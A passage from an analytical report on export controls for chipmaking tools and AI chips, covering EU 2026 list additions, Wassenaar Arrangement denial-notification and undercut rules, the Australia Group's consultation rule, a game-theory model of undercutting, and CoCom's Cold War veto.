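The new EU entries include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for cleaning single wafers, and for lithography with extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest circuit patterns. They also include equipment for the masks used in that process. The EU also expanded its controls on integrated circuits, and The Brussels Times reports that the additions include some advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies.

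Some of these additions came from further commitments by EU governments rather than from Wassenaar decisions. A year earlier, in the memorandum accompanying its 2025 update, the European Commission (2025) stated that the regimes had made few decisions because Russia's behaviour since its attack on Ukraine had made agreement difficult. It also reported that on 23 May 2025 the EU's member states had told it that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items.

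Wassenaar had not approved the items, although that phrase could suggest otherwise. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that they were risks that the regimes "could not" unanimously agree on but that EU governments endorsed.

In the 2025 update, the Commission introduced a "500" series for items that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The chipmaking tools that AEB lists for 2026 are under 3B501, and the integrated circuits are under 3A501. If the Commission kept its numbering convention, the controls on these tools and chips rest on commitments by some Wassenaar members, without the consensus of all 42.

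| Part of the 2026 EU update | Basis |
|---|---|
| Changes that Wassenaar members adopted in 2025 | Consensus of all participating states |
| Chipmaking tools under 3B501 | Commitments by some members, judging by the entry number |
| Integrated circuits under 3A501 | Commitments by some members, judging by the entry number |

Hogan Lovells attributes the lack of consensus to Russia, which has blocked updates to the Wassenaar list since 2022. Members nevertheless agreed on changes in December 2025. By then, several EU governments, including those of France, Germany and the Netherlands, had adopted national lists, which could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. The 500 series gives companies across the EU one set of entries to follow.

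Here national discretion helped the states that wanted more control. Russia could keep an item off the common list, but it could not stop another government from requiring a licence for that item at home. EU controls are also firmer than a Wassenaar commitment, because EU law requires member states to subject everything on the EU list to export controls, as the European Commission notes in a 2026 report.

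National authorities still decide each licence application, and they seldom refuse one for dual-use goods overall. EU member states authorised exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). They refused 487 exports worth €0.2 billion, according to the Commission's underlying figures. The refusals equalled about a quarter of 1% of the authorised value.

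Those totals cover every destination and every kind of dual-use good, and they predate the new entries. An authority could approve nearly everything and still refuse every order from a Chinese chip factory. The new entries let it refuse all of those orders or approve them all. EU governments also want to keep that choice. Ten days after the update took effect, they were resisting American pressure to extend US chip restrictions on China to Europe, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

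## Who is told of a refused licence, and when

A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can license a sale that another member has refused, but it might decide against the sale if it knew about the refusal. Members therefore send one another reports of refused licences, called denial notifications. These reports are more useful if they arrive soon and name the buyer.

### The reporting rules

Members report refusals faster and in more detail for items in the two annexes, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, than for items that appear only on the general dual-use list. More than three-quarters of dual-use items were outside the annexes in 2002, according to *Nonproliferation* (2002), a US GAO study of four export control regimes.

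The table gives the duties in the Wassenaar Arrangement's Initial Elements, as members had amended them by 2014.

| What a member reports | Items | Deadline | Expected details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused licences | General dual-use list | Twice a year, in aggregate | Destination country, item, quantity, number of refusals and reason, but not the buyer's name |
| Each refused licence | The two annexes | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 | Consignee, agents, end user, stated use, item, quantity and reason |
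| Licences granted or transfers made | The two annexes | Twice a year, in aggregate | Destination country, item and quantity, but not the buyer's name |
| A licence for an "essentially identical transaction" that another member refused in the past three years | The two annexes | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 | No separate list of contents |

These duties apply only to sales to countries outside the Arrangement. They cover a refused sale to a Chinese company but not to a Russian one, because Russia is a member. Russia also receives the other members' reports about Chinese buyers, which may make some governments reluctant to explain a refusal fully.

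A government can report more than the rules require. The lists of contents are only indicative, so it can add the buyer's name to a general-list report, but leaving the name out doesn't break its commitment. It can also send voluntary notifications beyond the agreed ones.

Members treat the information they exchange as confidential diplomatic communications. Companies and journalists therefore have no ordinary way to check which governments report their refusals.

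The undercut notice, in the last row of the table, is the only one of these duties that deals directly with undercutting. The Initial Elements do not define "essentially identical", so a government that licenses a slightly newer machine for the same factory, or the same machine for a sister company, can argue that the transaction is different and that it owes no notice.

When a member approves an export that another member has refused, the Initial Elements require it only to give notice, which it can do after granting the licence. GAO read the rule the same way in 2002, noting that Wassenaar members did not have to consult first, unlike members of the other three regimes. A 2023 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, makes the common error of stating that Wassenaar members must consult before approving such an export.

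### Refusals that members need not report

Members have to report a refusal only when their reasons for it are "relevant to the purposes of the Arrangement". A refusal meant to slow a country's chip industry may not meet this test.

The refusal in the Emcore case would easily have met it, because American officials feared the Chinese buyer would divert the machine to military use, and guarding against diversion is one of the Arrangement's stated purposes.

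A government might refuse to license an etching machine for a commercial memory-chip factory only to protect its own industry's lead. That reason has no basis in the Arrangement's purposes and is hard to reconcile with the pledge not to impede bona fide civil transactions. The government would have no duty to report the refusal.

Officials may also want to hold back a rival's whole chip industry because better chips would eventually give its army better weapons. This reason arguably qualifies, since members undertake to keep transfers from enhancing military capabilities that undermine security. But one etching machine is many steps removed from a future weapon, and another member could reasonably call the sale civil.

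In practice the refusing government decides whether a refusal is relevant to the Arrangement, because it writes the reason and the other members do not see its licensing files. It can stress the military risk if it wants other members to refuse the same buyer, or treat the refusal as irrelevant and report nothing if it would rather avoid an argument about civil trade.

The United States has made a similar argument in the Australia Group. GAO found that American officials had not told the group about 27 refusals since 1996 to license items on its control lists, for destinations that included China, India and Syria. The State Department replied that it did not have to report them, because the government had refused the licences for reasons other than preventing the spread of chemical and biological weapons. But its own documents showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the 27 applications for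 those weapons concerns. Officials of the group's secretariat also disagreed with the State Department and wanted members to report every refusal of a listed item. The argument would be stronger in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founding text requires members to report only refusals made for relevant reasons.

A strict policy of denial may also leave a government with few refusals to report. Officials told GAO that Australia, France and Japan informally discouraged companies from applying for licences that would probably be refused. Those governments did not report such cases because they had not formally refused anything. If toolmakers learn that their government will refuse every licence for sales to Chinese chip factories, many will stop applying, and the other members will receive fewer notices even though the policy has become stricter.

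### One refusal on two timelines

Suppose state A refuses a licence on 1 March for an item in one of the annexes. The buyer places the same order in state B, which knows nothing of the refusal and licenses the sale on 20 March. The table shows what each government must report if both take the full time allowed, and what changes if the item is only on the general list. The Initial Elements do not fix the dates of the half-yearly reports, so the table assumes they cover January to June and July to December.

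| Date | Item in an annex | Item on the general list only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A refuses the licence | A refuses the licence |
| 20 March | B licenses the sale | B licenses the sale |
| 30 April | Last day for A to report its refusal, with the buyer's name | No report due |
| 19 May | Last day for B to report its approval | No report due |
| July or later | A and B have already reported | A includes the refusal in its half-yearly report, without the buyer's name |

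For the annex item, B may hear of the refusal 41 days after licensing the sale. Goods that the exporter had in stock could have left the country well before then. Even if A reports within the preferred 30 days, its notice arrives on 31 March, which is still too late. A would have to report within 19 days for B to hear before it decides. The chair of one of the regimes told GAO that even a month's delay gave a country more than enough time to find another supplier.

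The notice can still be useful when it arrives after the licence. A large machine built to order may not ship for months, and B could suspend the licence if its own law allowed it. But the Arrangement does not require B to do so. B must only send the other members the undercut notice, which it can do as late as 19 May, assuming that the 60 days run from the approval.

The undercut notice also depends on A reporting its refusal. If A is a month late and reports on 30 May, B's deadline passes before B knows it has anything to report. The Initial Elements do not provide for this case.

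Even if B knew about the refusal, perhaps because A reported it within a week, B could still license the sale on 20 March and wait until 19 May to tell the others.

The timeline for general-list items is far worse for A. The other members learn of its refusal at least four months later, as part of a total for a country and an item. An official in B might read that A refused three licences for etching machines to China, but could not tell whether B's customer was one of the three buyers. B never has to report its approval, because the undercut notice and the half-yearly reports on granted licences both cover only annex items. A could ask B about the sale through diplomatic channels, as the Initial Elements allow, but would first need some reason to suspect the sale had happened.

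### Where members have listed chipmaking tools and AI chips

The annexes contain neither the main chipmaking tools nor AI chips. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022), the electronics section of the Sensitive List covers powerful microwave amplifiers and transistors, atomic clocks built for space, and some related software and know-how. The list's computer section covers only radiation-hardened machines. The Very Sensitive List has no entries in either category.

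The Sensitive List once included a chipmaking tool. Its only entry number for such equipment, 3.B.1.a.2., now carries the note "Not used since 2011". The entry presumably covered metal organic chemical vapour deposition machines, since GAO found in 2008 that these were the only chipmaking tools on the list. In 2008, a government that licensed one of these machines for a buyer that another member had recently turned down had to tell every other member within 60 days. Governments no longer have to give that notice for these machines.

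Members have revised the lists every year since 2022 but have probably not moved chip items into the annexes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, takes its item descriptions directly from the Wassenaar Sensitive List. BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774* (2024) includes no chipmaking tools or AI chips, and CustomsMobile's copy, checked in August 2026, has the same entries. The American copy could be out of date, because the United States has sometimes taken more than a year to adopt Wassenaar changes. But the Wassenaar Arrangement's statement on its December 2025 meeting does not mention chips among the main changes either.

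So the chipmaking tools and advanced chips that members have agreed to control are almost certainly on the general list only. Governments report refused licences for these items twice a year without naming the buyer, and they do not have to report undercuts.

Even the half-yearly reporting duty does not cover some of the newest European controls. It applies only to items on the Wassenaar list, and Hogan Lovells explains that the EU's "500" series consists of items that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on. If the chipmaking tools under 3B501 follow that convention, a Dutch or German official who refuses to license one for a Chinese factory does not have to report the refusal to the Wassenaar members.

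Members could bring chip items under the faster rules by adding them to the Sensitive List. American guidance for exporters, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes the items on that list as "militarily critical". Supporters would have to show that a machine used mainly to make civil chips fits this description, and all 42 governments, including Russia's, would have to agree. Members would also have to start reporting the licences they grant for these items, which governments with large sales to China may not want to do.

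### How promptly members reported

Wassenaar members often missed even the slow deadlines for reporting denials. GAO examined reports from 1997 to 2001 and found that members sent their denial notifications on schedule only about 36% of the time. The Wassenaar Secretariat objected that any analysis would be flawed until it had finished entering the notifications into a new database, which it expected to do in early 2003. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but according to GAO, American and foreign officials agreed that reporting across the regimes needed to be faster.

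The United States caused part of the delay, because its officials used to wait until an exporter had finished or given up an appeal before reporting a refusal to the other members. In August 2002 officials at BIS recommended reporting a refusal as soon as the government told the exporter it intended to refuse the licence. The State Department suggested asking exporters to give up their appeals, or sending the other members a provisional notice in the meantime.

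Many governments in the four regimes had never reported a refusal. Their share of the membership ranged from 45% in one regime to 65% in another, though GAO did not identify which. Three countries had sent 66% of the 951 notifications that GAO counted across all four.

Some governments may have reported no refusals because they had none, as could happen in a small country with no chipmaking industry. Officials suggested that some members received few applications or had refused none, but GAO could not check this because it had no access to other countries' licensing records. Nobody could tell which governments had nothing to report and which had failed to report, and GAO found no sign that any regime had investigated, even though an internal analysis in 2000 had recommended that one of them do so.

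The State Department took a more relaxed view. It told GAO that the study had not revealed any shortcomings that mattered for non-proliferation.

There is little later evidence on how promptly members report. Most members gained access to an electronic system in January 2002, which lets a government post a refusal almost as soon as it makes the decision. The State Department could retrieve notifications from this system in minutes, but it took six months to supply GAO with the same kind of information from the paper files of the Australia Group and the missile regime. The system has probably made notices quicker to send and find, but it cannot shorten the time a government spends deciding whether a refusal is final and whether it must be reported.

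The 36% figure therefore describes an older, mostly paper system and may not match today's rate. Members had still not shortened the 60-day limit by 2014. The Wassenaar Arrangement's statement on 2025 says that members continued to exchange information on transfers, but it gives no figures for refusals, late reports or undercuts.

### What the notices can still do

Late notices can still help with the next order. An official who learns in May that another government refused a buyer in March can look more carefully when that buyer applies again in September. For annex items, the notice includes the names and addresses of the end user and any agents, and the reason for the refusal. Over several years, members can build a shared record of suspicious buyers and their intermediaries.

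This record is most useful against a buyer that hides its purpose. A missile programme may order parts through several front companies, and refusals in different countries can reveal a pattern that no single government would see. American officials showed GAO how they could search the Nuclear Suppliers Group's electronic system for signs that a country was shopping for controlled items among several members.

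The record is less useful for denying technology to a whole country. A government that intends to refuse every advanced chip factory in China does not need a notice that a particular factory is suspect. It may need to identify companies elsewhere that buy for Chinese factories, but the half-yearly reports on general-list items will rarely help, because they do not have to name anyone.

Members can also share such information through the Wassenaar Arrangement's general information exchange, which covers risks rather than individual licences. Its suggested topics include procurement networks, sensitive end users and the technology that a project still lacks. A government could use it to warn the others about a chip factory looking for a particular machine. But members decide what to contribute, so the exchange works best among governments that already share the concern.

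The undercut notice has a different benefit, because it makes a government admit to the other members that it approved what one of them had refused. Some governments may refuse a sale to avoid that embarrassment. The notice also gives the government that refused the licence a specific case to raise with the one that approved it. In 2002 the Wassenaar Arrangement was the only one of the four regimes that expected members to report approvals. The other three had rules on consultation, but GAO found it hard to assess whether members followed them without information on approved licences.

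The benefit is limited to annex items, and even for those, the half-yearly reports on approvals are a poor check on whether governments send the required undercut notices. American officials told GAO that members combined the figures too heavily for anyone to identify undercuts or recipients. Members do not have to report approvals at all for chipmaking tools on the general list. A government that has refused such a sale is more likely to learn of an undercut from the company that lost the order.

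## The missing no-undercut rule and the Australia Group's version

A Wassenaar member that licenses a sale another member has refused must, at most, notify the other members afterwards. Members of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons, have promised to consult one another before such a sale. Around 2000, American diplomats tried to add a similar promise to the Wassenaar Arrangement but failed.

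### Three rules that are easy to confuse

Officials and scholars use the term "no-undercut" for promises of very different strength. Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, use it for a strict rule under which states must deny any sale that another member has refused. GAO's 2002 study of the four main regimes used it for a duty to consult the refusing government before approving such a sale. The Australia Group has only this weaker rule, so confusing the two makes the group seem much stronger than it is.

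The table shows what each rule would have required of Germany in the Emcore case, in which a German company sold a Chinese institute the kind of machine that Washington had refused to license.

| Rule | What Germany would have had to do | Regimes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | License the sale if it wished, and tell the other members afterwards | Wassenaar Arrangement, for items in its two annexes |
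| Consultation | Talk to Washington before licensing the sale, then decide for itself | Australia Group, Nuclear Suppliers Group, Missile Technology Control Regime |
| Prohibition | Refuse the licence | None of the four |

Only a consultation requirement or a prohibition counts as a no-undercut rule, because a notice requirement applies only after a government has licensed the sale. Even a prohibition is narrower than CoCom's veto, because it applies only when a member has already refused the same sale, whereas a CoCom exception needed every member's consent from the start.

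### The Australia Group's text

The Australia Group's rule is a short paragraph near the end of the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). If one participant has refused a licence for an export, another will license an "essentially identical" export only after consulting the first. The duty lapses if the refusal has expired or the first government has rescinded it. The guidelines do not fix how long a refusal lasts. (Wassenaar's undercut notice looks back three years.)

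Unlike Wassenaar's founding text, the Australia Group's guidelines define "essentially identical". The item must be the same chemical or biological agent or, for equipment, have "the same or similar specifications and performance". It must also be going to the same consignee, the party that receives the goods. The consignee condition could be read as applying only to equipment. But then a refusal to sell a common chemical to one suspicious firm would oblige members to consult over sales of that chemical to anyone, which is unlikely to be what they intended.

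Suppose state A refuses to license corrosion-resistant pumps for a pesticide company. If the company orders similar pumps from a manufacturer in state B, B must consult A, even if the pumps are of a different make. If the company orders valves instead, or a sister company orders the pumps, the rule does not apply. The guidelines partly make up for this by telling officials to consider whether another government has previously refused the end user, and to look at the role of distributors and brokers. A careful official in B would therefore probably ask A about the sister company too, though the rule would not require it.

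The rule also excludes refusals under catch-all controls, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. Participants must have such controls under the guidelines, but are only encouraged to share information about the resulting refusals. The guidelines do not explain the exclusion, though differences in national law are a likely reason. In 2002 GAO found that some governments had to show an exporter knew for certain that the goods would support a weapons programme, while American officials could act if the exporter suspected it. A government might therefore agree with another's refusal but lack the legal power to refuse the same export.

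After consulting A, B may approve the sale. The guidelines leave the decision to "the sole and sovereign judgment of the Government" and do not require B to get A's agreement or even to give A its reasons. A government that had already decided could presumably satisfy the rule with a brief conversation.

But the guidelines also contain a promise that Wassenaar's founding text does not. Participants undertake to refuse an export if they judge that the buyer intends the goods for a chemical or biological weapons programme, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. So when A and B consult, they are answering the same question. If A shows B what it knows about the pesticide company and B is persuaded, B's own commitment obliges it to refuse.

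The rule depends on members reporting their refusals. The Australia Group's secretariat describes it as covering refusals made for reasons of chemical and biological non-proliferation. The State Department drew a similar distinction between those refusals and others when it defended its failure to report 27 refusals to the group. Fifteen of the 27 involved chemicals that could serve as precursors, the ingredients for making a toxic agent. If one of the buyers had applied to another member, officials there would have had no record of the refusal and so no reason to call Washington.

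### The other two regimes and the record of consultation

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime had the same kind of rule in 2002, according to GAO. Members of the nuclear group also agreed to sell nuclear equipment and material only to countries that accepted international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. This settled many cases in advance, because a country that did not accept the inspections was ineligible whichever member it approached.

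Little is known about how often members of these groups consult, or how often the second government then refuses, partly because the three regimes did not collect reports of approved licences. In May 2002 the United States proposed that members of the nuclear group start reporting approvals. Members discussed the idea in September but worried that this would reveal companies' commercial information. One State Department official told GAO that the reports were unnecessary because members policed themselves and the policy rested on trust.

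How well the rule could have worked depended partly on how quickly members learned of each other's refusals. In 2002 the nuclear group circulated a refusal electronically within about two days of receiving it. The Australia Group sent out paper copies once a week, and the missile regime once a month. A buyer who moved quickly after a refusal could have obtained a licence from a second government before it learned that it should consult the first.

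Henry Sokolski, who had worked on non-proliferation at the Pentagon for four years, told a Senate hearing in April 2000 that no-undercut rules combined with catch-all controls could work in theory but did not in practice (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls*, 2000). He gave no examples, and he urged the committee's staff to find out how far behind the refusal notices were.

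There is better evidence on whether governments give way when their partners object before a sale. Between 1998 and 2002, the State Department sent 11 regime members other than Russia at least 34 formal protests questioning their proposed exports. GAO did not report how many of those sales went ahead.

Russia also went ahead with a disputed sale, of nuclear fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. India had not accepted inspection of all its nuclear facilities, and at a special meeting in December 2000, 32 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 34 members declared that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia claimed a safety exemption and shipped the fuel the next month. The case did not test the no-undercut rule, because no earlier refusal was at issue. But it shows that a determined seller can go ahead despite objections from almost every other member, even in a regime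 whose members broadly agree about the danger.

Non-proliferation experts told GAO that the Australia Group had cut off some sources of supply and raised the cost of acquiring chemical weapons, and that some countries had given up trying. But governments were also using treaties, diplomacy and intelligence against the same programmes, and nobody has separated out the effect of the consultation rule.

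### Why two worried governments might both sell

A simple game shows what a no-undercut rule could add. Suppose governments A and B each have a company that makes the same machine, and both distrust the buyer who wants it. If neither sells, each government gets 5, the value it places on the buyer going without. If both sell, they share the business and get 4 each. If only one sells, it gets 8. The other gets 0, because its company has lost the order and the buyer has the machine anyway.

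| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A sells** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B refuses, A gets 8 by selling and 5 by refusing. If B sells, A gets 4 by selling and 0 by refusing. A therefore does better by selling in either case, and so does B. They both sell and get 4 each, though each would have got 5 if both had refused.

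This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Smith and Udis, drawing on earlier work by Paul Levine and Smith, find the same dilemma in arms export control. Like members of a cartel, suppliers share an interest in restricting sales, but each has an interest in cheating if it can avoid detection.

A government that sells what the other has refused may also suffer a political penalty, c, such as an awkward meeting, a formal protest or a loss of goodwill on some other matter. Selling alone is then worth 8 − c. Joint refusal is worth 5 to each government, so a government that expects the other to refuse will refuse too if c is more than 3. Joint refusal is then stable, because neither government gains by breaking it.

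Joint selling is also stable, however large c becomes. If both governments sell, neither has undercut a refusal, so c applies to neither, and a government that switched to refusing would fall from 4 to 0. When the two decide without knowing each other's choice, the result depends on what each expects the other to do. If c is 4, a government does better on average by refusing only if the chance that the other will refuse is, in its estimate, above 80%. If c is 7, that threshold falls to 50%.

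A prompt notice removes this guesswork. Suppose A decides first and B learns of the decision before making its own. If A refuses and c is more than 3, B will refuse too. A can foresee this, so it refuses and gets 5 instead of the 4 it would get by selling. For most dual-use goods, Wassenaar's half-yearly reports arrive too late, so B has to decide without knowing whether A has refused. A duty to consult would not help, because B would not know there was a refusal to discuss.

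The result changes again if B sees no threat in the buyer and puts no value on denying it the technology. Joint refusal is then worth 0 to B, so B will undercut A unless c is more than 8. If c is between 3 and 8, the rule can stop two worried governments from undercutting each other, but it fails if only one of them is worried. A may then sell as well, since it gets 4 by selling and 0 by refusing once it knows that B will sell.

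The numbers are only illustrative, and the game leaves out some reasons a government might refuse a sale when the buyer can go elsewhere. It may not want to contribute to a weapons programme, or it may hope that the second-best supplier will take longer to deliver its machine.

Real governments also face the same choice repeatedly, which gives them another way to sustain joint refusal. Each can threaten to sell freely from then on if the other undercuts it. If there is no political penalty, undercutting then brings 8 once and 4 on every later order, while joint refusal brings 5 on every order. Joint refusal lasts only if each government values the next order at least 75% as much as the present one. If governments discover only half of all undercuts, the figure rises to about 86%. Smith and Udis warn that such strategies are vulnerable to poor monitoring, and Wassenaar's monitoring is poor,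 since members do not report approvals of general-list items.

Game theory does not make firm predictions here, they add, but it suggests that five things matter: the payoffs, how much governments care about the future, how well they can watch one another, whether their threats are credible, and who moves first. A consultation rule with prompt notices helps governments watch one another and shows who moved first, and it may make undercutting politically harder. The rule does little, though, to convince a government that a buyer is dangerous.

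### American attempts to add the rule

The United States first asked for a veto, not just consultation. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in April 2000 that Washington had repeatedly proposed one in various forms in 1993 and 1994, while the allies were negotiating CoCom's replacement. The allies refused because they thought the military threat that had justified a veto was gone. They also suspected that Washington would use a veto to enforce its own sanctions against countries such as Iran and Cuba, and doubted that it would respect a veto against itself.

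By 1999, when members reviewed how the Arrangement was working, the American aim was narrower. John Holum, a senior State Department adviser who led the US delegation to that December's Plenary, wanted members to report individual refusals for all dual-use items, as they already did for those in the annexes. A government about to approve a sale would then know of an earlier refusal and could consult the government that had made it. Holum told the senators that this was the most important single step members could take. He acknowledged that "you cannot force somebody not to sell", but said a government that undercut another would at least come under a lot of pressure.

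In terms of the game, Holum was asking for the prompt notice and hoping for a high c. He and Reinsch made several trips abroad before the Plenary to win support, but members agreed only to a modest increase in reporting on arms transfers. Holum's written testimony in *Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls* still included "some form of a no-undercut provision" among goals he called ambitious but attainable.

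Russia was one obstacle to stricter rules. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the hearing, understood that Russia was among the members most reluctant to accept prior notification or limits on undercutting. Two years later, several non-proliferation experts told GAO that Russia had hindered agreement on including more information in refusal notices. One government added that consensus came more easily in the Australia Group because Russia was not a member.

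Russia was not solely to blame, though. Holum also wrote in his testimony that the former CoCom partners, most of them American allies, opposed any CoCom-like regime not directly related to weapons of mass destruction. A consultation rule is much weaker than CoCom's veto, so they may have objected to it less. But they had little reason to welcome American pressure over sales they considered harmless. Reinsch testified that Japan, the Netherlands and Germany had told Washington they would sell chipmaking tools to China even if the United States would not.

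Thompson also asked whether the rule could "turn around and bite us" if an ally refused a buyer that the United States wanted to supply. Holum replied that Washington would have to defend its decision, but that this would seldom happen because the United States controlled exports more aggressively than anyone else. His answer explains why the rule appealed to Washington and why other governments might resist it. Because the United States refused buyers most often, it would start most of the consultations, and other governments would usually be the ones defending their decisions to supply.

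Congress had meanwhile asked a study group to design a new "COCOM-like agreement", and the group's report appeared in April 2001. The executive summary, which the US government's Washington File news service reprinted in *Congressional Export Controls Study Group's Report* (2001), recommends fuller exchanges of information in the Wassenaar Arrangement and a larger role for its Secretariat, but does not mention a no-undercut rule. It proposes stricter controls through a "coalition of the willing" outside the Arrangement. Members would apply identical controls on the most sensitive technologies, write them into binding national law and, in return, trade more freely with one another.

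The study group's proposal offered governments freer trade, which they could lose by undercutting, whereas Holum relied on embarrassment to discourage it. Smith and Udis also suggest rewarding compliance, and they cite the promise of space cooperation with the United States, which encouraged Russia to observe the missile regime's restrictions. A government that saw no threat in the buyer might still refuse a sale if membership of the coalition were worth more to it. The coalition would also not have needed Russia's consent.

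Committees of both houses of Congress worked on a new Export Administration Act in the same year. One part of the bill authorised American participation in the multilateral regimes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 2001*. Congress could tell American diplomats to seek a no-undercut rule for the Wassenaar Arrangement, but all the other members had to agree to it. The founding text still contained no such rule in 2014.

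### From weapons precursors to commercial technology

If Wassenaar's members had adopted the Australia Group's no-undercut rule word for word, it would probably have helped them less than it helps the Australia Group's members, because the two groups would be consulting about different questions.

Every state in the Australia Group belongs to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, so the members already agree that these weapons are dangerous. If two of them disagree about an order for pumps, they disagree about the buyer, and evidence can settle the matter. For example, one may know of a front company or a false address that the other has missed. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, finds that the group has had no major reform in ten years, even though its members are more like-minded than those of the other regimes.

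Two governments may agree on every fact about a commercial chip factory in China and still disagree about selling it an etching machine, because one thinks a stronger Chinese chip industry is a danger in itself and the other regards the factory as a good customer. Talking about the order will not remove that difference. Wassenaar's members have had trouble agreeing even about weapons. *Strengthening Multilateral Export Controls* (Beck, Craft and colleagues, 2002) reports that in 2002 the members could not agree whether arms transfers to South Asia were potentially destabilising. The report drew on interviews and surveys of more than a hundred officials and experts on the four regimes.

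American diplomats had in effect already tried consultation over commercial technology. Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the United States had repeatedly asked European governments not to sell advanced machine tools and chipmaking equipment to China, and that the requests had "not been very successful". In recent years the United States had approved the sale of only two five-axis machine tools to China, while its Wassenaar partners had approved more than 20. A formal rule might have made the requests harder to ignore, but the European governments already knew that the United States objected when they approved the sales.

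A consultation rule also applies only after a member has refused a licence. Reinsch gave the example of Project 909, a Chinese chip venture. Japan approved a joint venture using the most advanced chipmaking equipment while Washington was still debating whether American companies could apply for a licence. Because no licence had been refused, the Australia Group's rule would not have required Japan to consult anyone.

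Although Sokolski complained about the practice, he was more hopeful about the principle. He thought governments wasted time on general arguments about which goods to control for which countries, and would do better to refuse a particular item, explain to an ally what harm it would do in a particular place, and ask the ally not to undercut the refusal. That could work for some commercial goods. In the Emcore case, German officials might have taken the American evidence about military diversion seriously if they had been required to hear it before licensing the sale.

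The outcome would depend heavily on how much of its evidence Washington could share. Holum described a constant struggle to release intelligence to the governments he was trying to influence, because doing so might expose how American agencies had obtained it. A German official who heard only that the institute was "of concern" would have had little reason to block a real order.

The commercial stakes are also higher in Wassenaar. The Australia Group's secretariat says its controls have only a minimal effect on total trade, because members refuse an export only when they have a particular concern about diversion. A company that loses such an order can sell the same pumps to other chemical plants, but a toolmaker whose government refuses exports to every Chinese chip factory loses a whole market. That loss falls mainly on the few countries that make the tools. *Challenges to Multilateral Export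 Controls* (Brockmann 2019) finds that perceived unequal burdens of this kind already hamper governments' efforts to harmonise their controls.

Consultation would also raise a commercial concern. If Germany had asked Washington about the Hebei institute's order, it would have revealed that a German company was about to win the sale over Emcore, an American bidder. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were uneasy about disclosing such information even after they had approved an export.

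The same-consignee test suits a policy aimed at suspicious buyers much better than one aimed at a country. A government that wanted to keep etching machines out of China would have to refuse each factory separately and then consult over each one, and a new company's factory would have no refusal against it. If members widened the test to cover every buyer in a country, a single refusal would oblige all the other suppliers to consult about all their sales of that machine to China. Governments that had declined to treat China as a target would be unlikely to agree to that.

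## CoCom's veto over individual exports

Consultation lets a government argue against a sale before another government licenses it. Until the end of 1993, any member of CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, could stop another member from selling a highly controlled item to a communist country, because such sales first needed every member's consent.

### Lists, levels and exceptions

CoCom had three lists, covering munitions, nuclear equipment and dual-use industrial goods. Members seldom disagreed about arms or reactors. Most of their work concerned the industrial list, which included machine tools, jet engines and computers. Members kept the lists secret, but not very successfully. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter in a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), explains how an outsider could reconstruct the industrial list from the published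 American one. The American list marked the items that only the United States controlled, and the rest were CoCom's.

Members also decided by consensus which countries were "proscribed", meaning subject to the embargo, as they did for lists and sales. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a report on American export controls, defines consensus as the absence of dissent, so a member could let a decision pass without supporting it.

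The veto did not cover every listed item. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter in a 1987 National Academies study, describes five levels of control.

| Level | What the seller's government had to do |
|---|---|
| General embargo | Obtain a general exception, which any member could block |
| Favourable consideration | Submit each case to CoCom, which looked kindly on sales that met set conditions |
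| One-time review | Submit the product for a decision within 45 days, after which later sales faced lighter rules or none |
| Notification | Approve the sale itself and notify CoCom 30 days before shipment |
| National discretion | Approve the sale itself and send CoCom monthly statistics |

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) reports that about half the goods on CoCom's industrial list were at the level of national discretion, so CoCom left many licences to each state, as the Wassenaar Arrangement does with all of them. But even at the lower levels, CoCom members told one another more about approved sales than Wassenaar members do for general-list items. They reported these sales either before shipment or in monthly statistics.

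CoCom could permit a one-time export of an embargoed item to a proscribed country, known as a general exception. A Dutch company that wanted to sell an advanced computer to a Hungarian factory in the 1970s, for example, applied first to its own government. If Dutch officials favoured the sale, they sent a request to CoCom, whose delegates met every week in Paris. Each government studied the computer's specifications, the buyer and the stated use, and then recommended full approval, partial approval or refusal. Members could also ask the Dutch to supply a less powerful model or to accept limits on how the factory used it. The request failed if any government still objected.

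CoCom's rules called for a decision on each export request within 18 days. If members had not decided by then, they had another two weeks, and the requesting government could allow further extensions a week at a time.

### The record from 1974 to 1977

OTA's study includes the outcome of exception requests over four years.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Requests from the United States |
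|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 567 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 798 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 457 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 419 |

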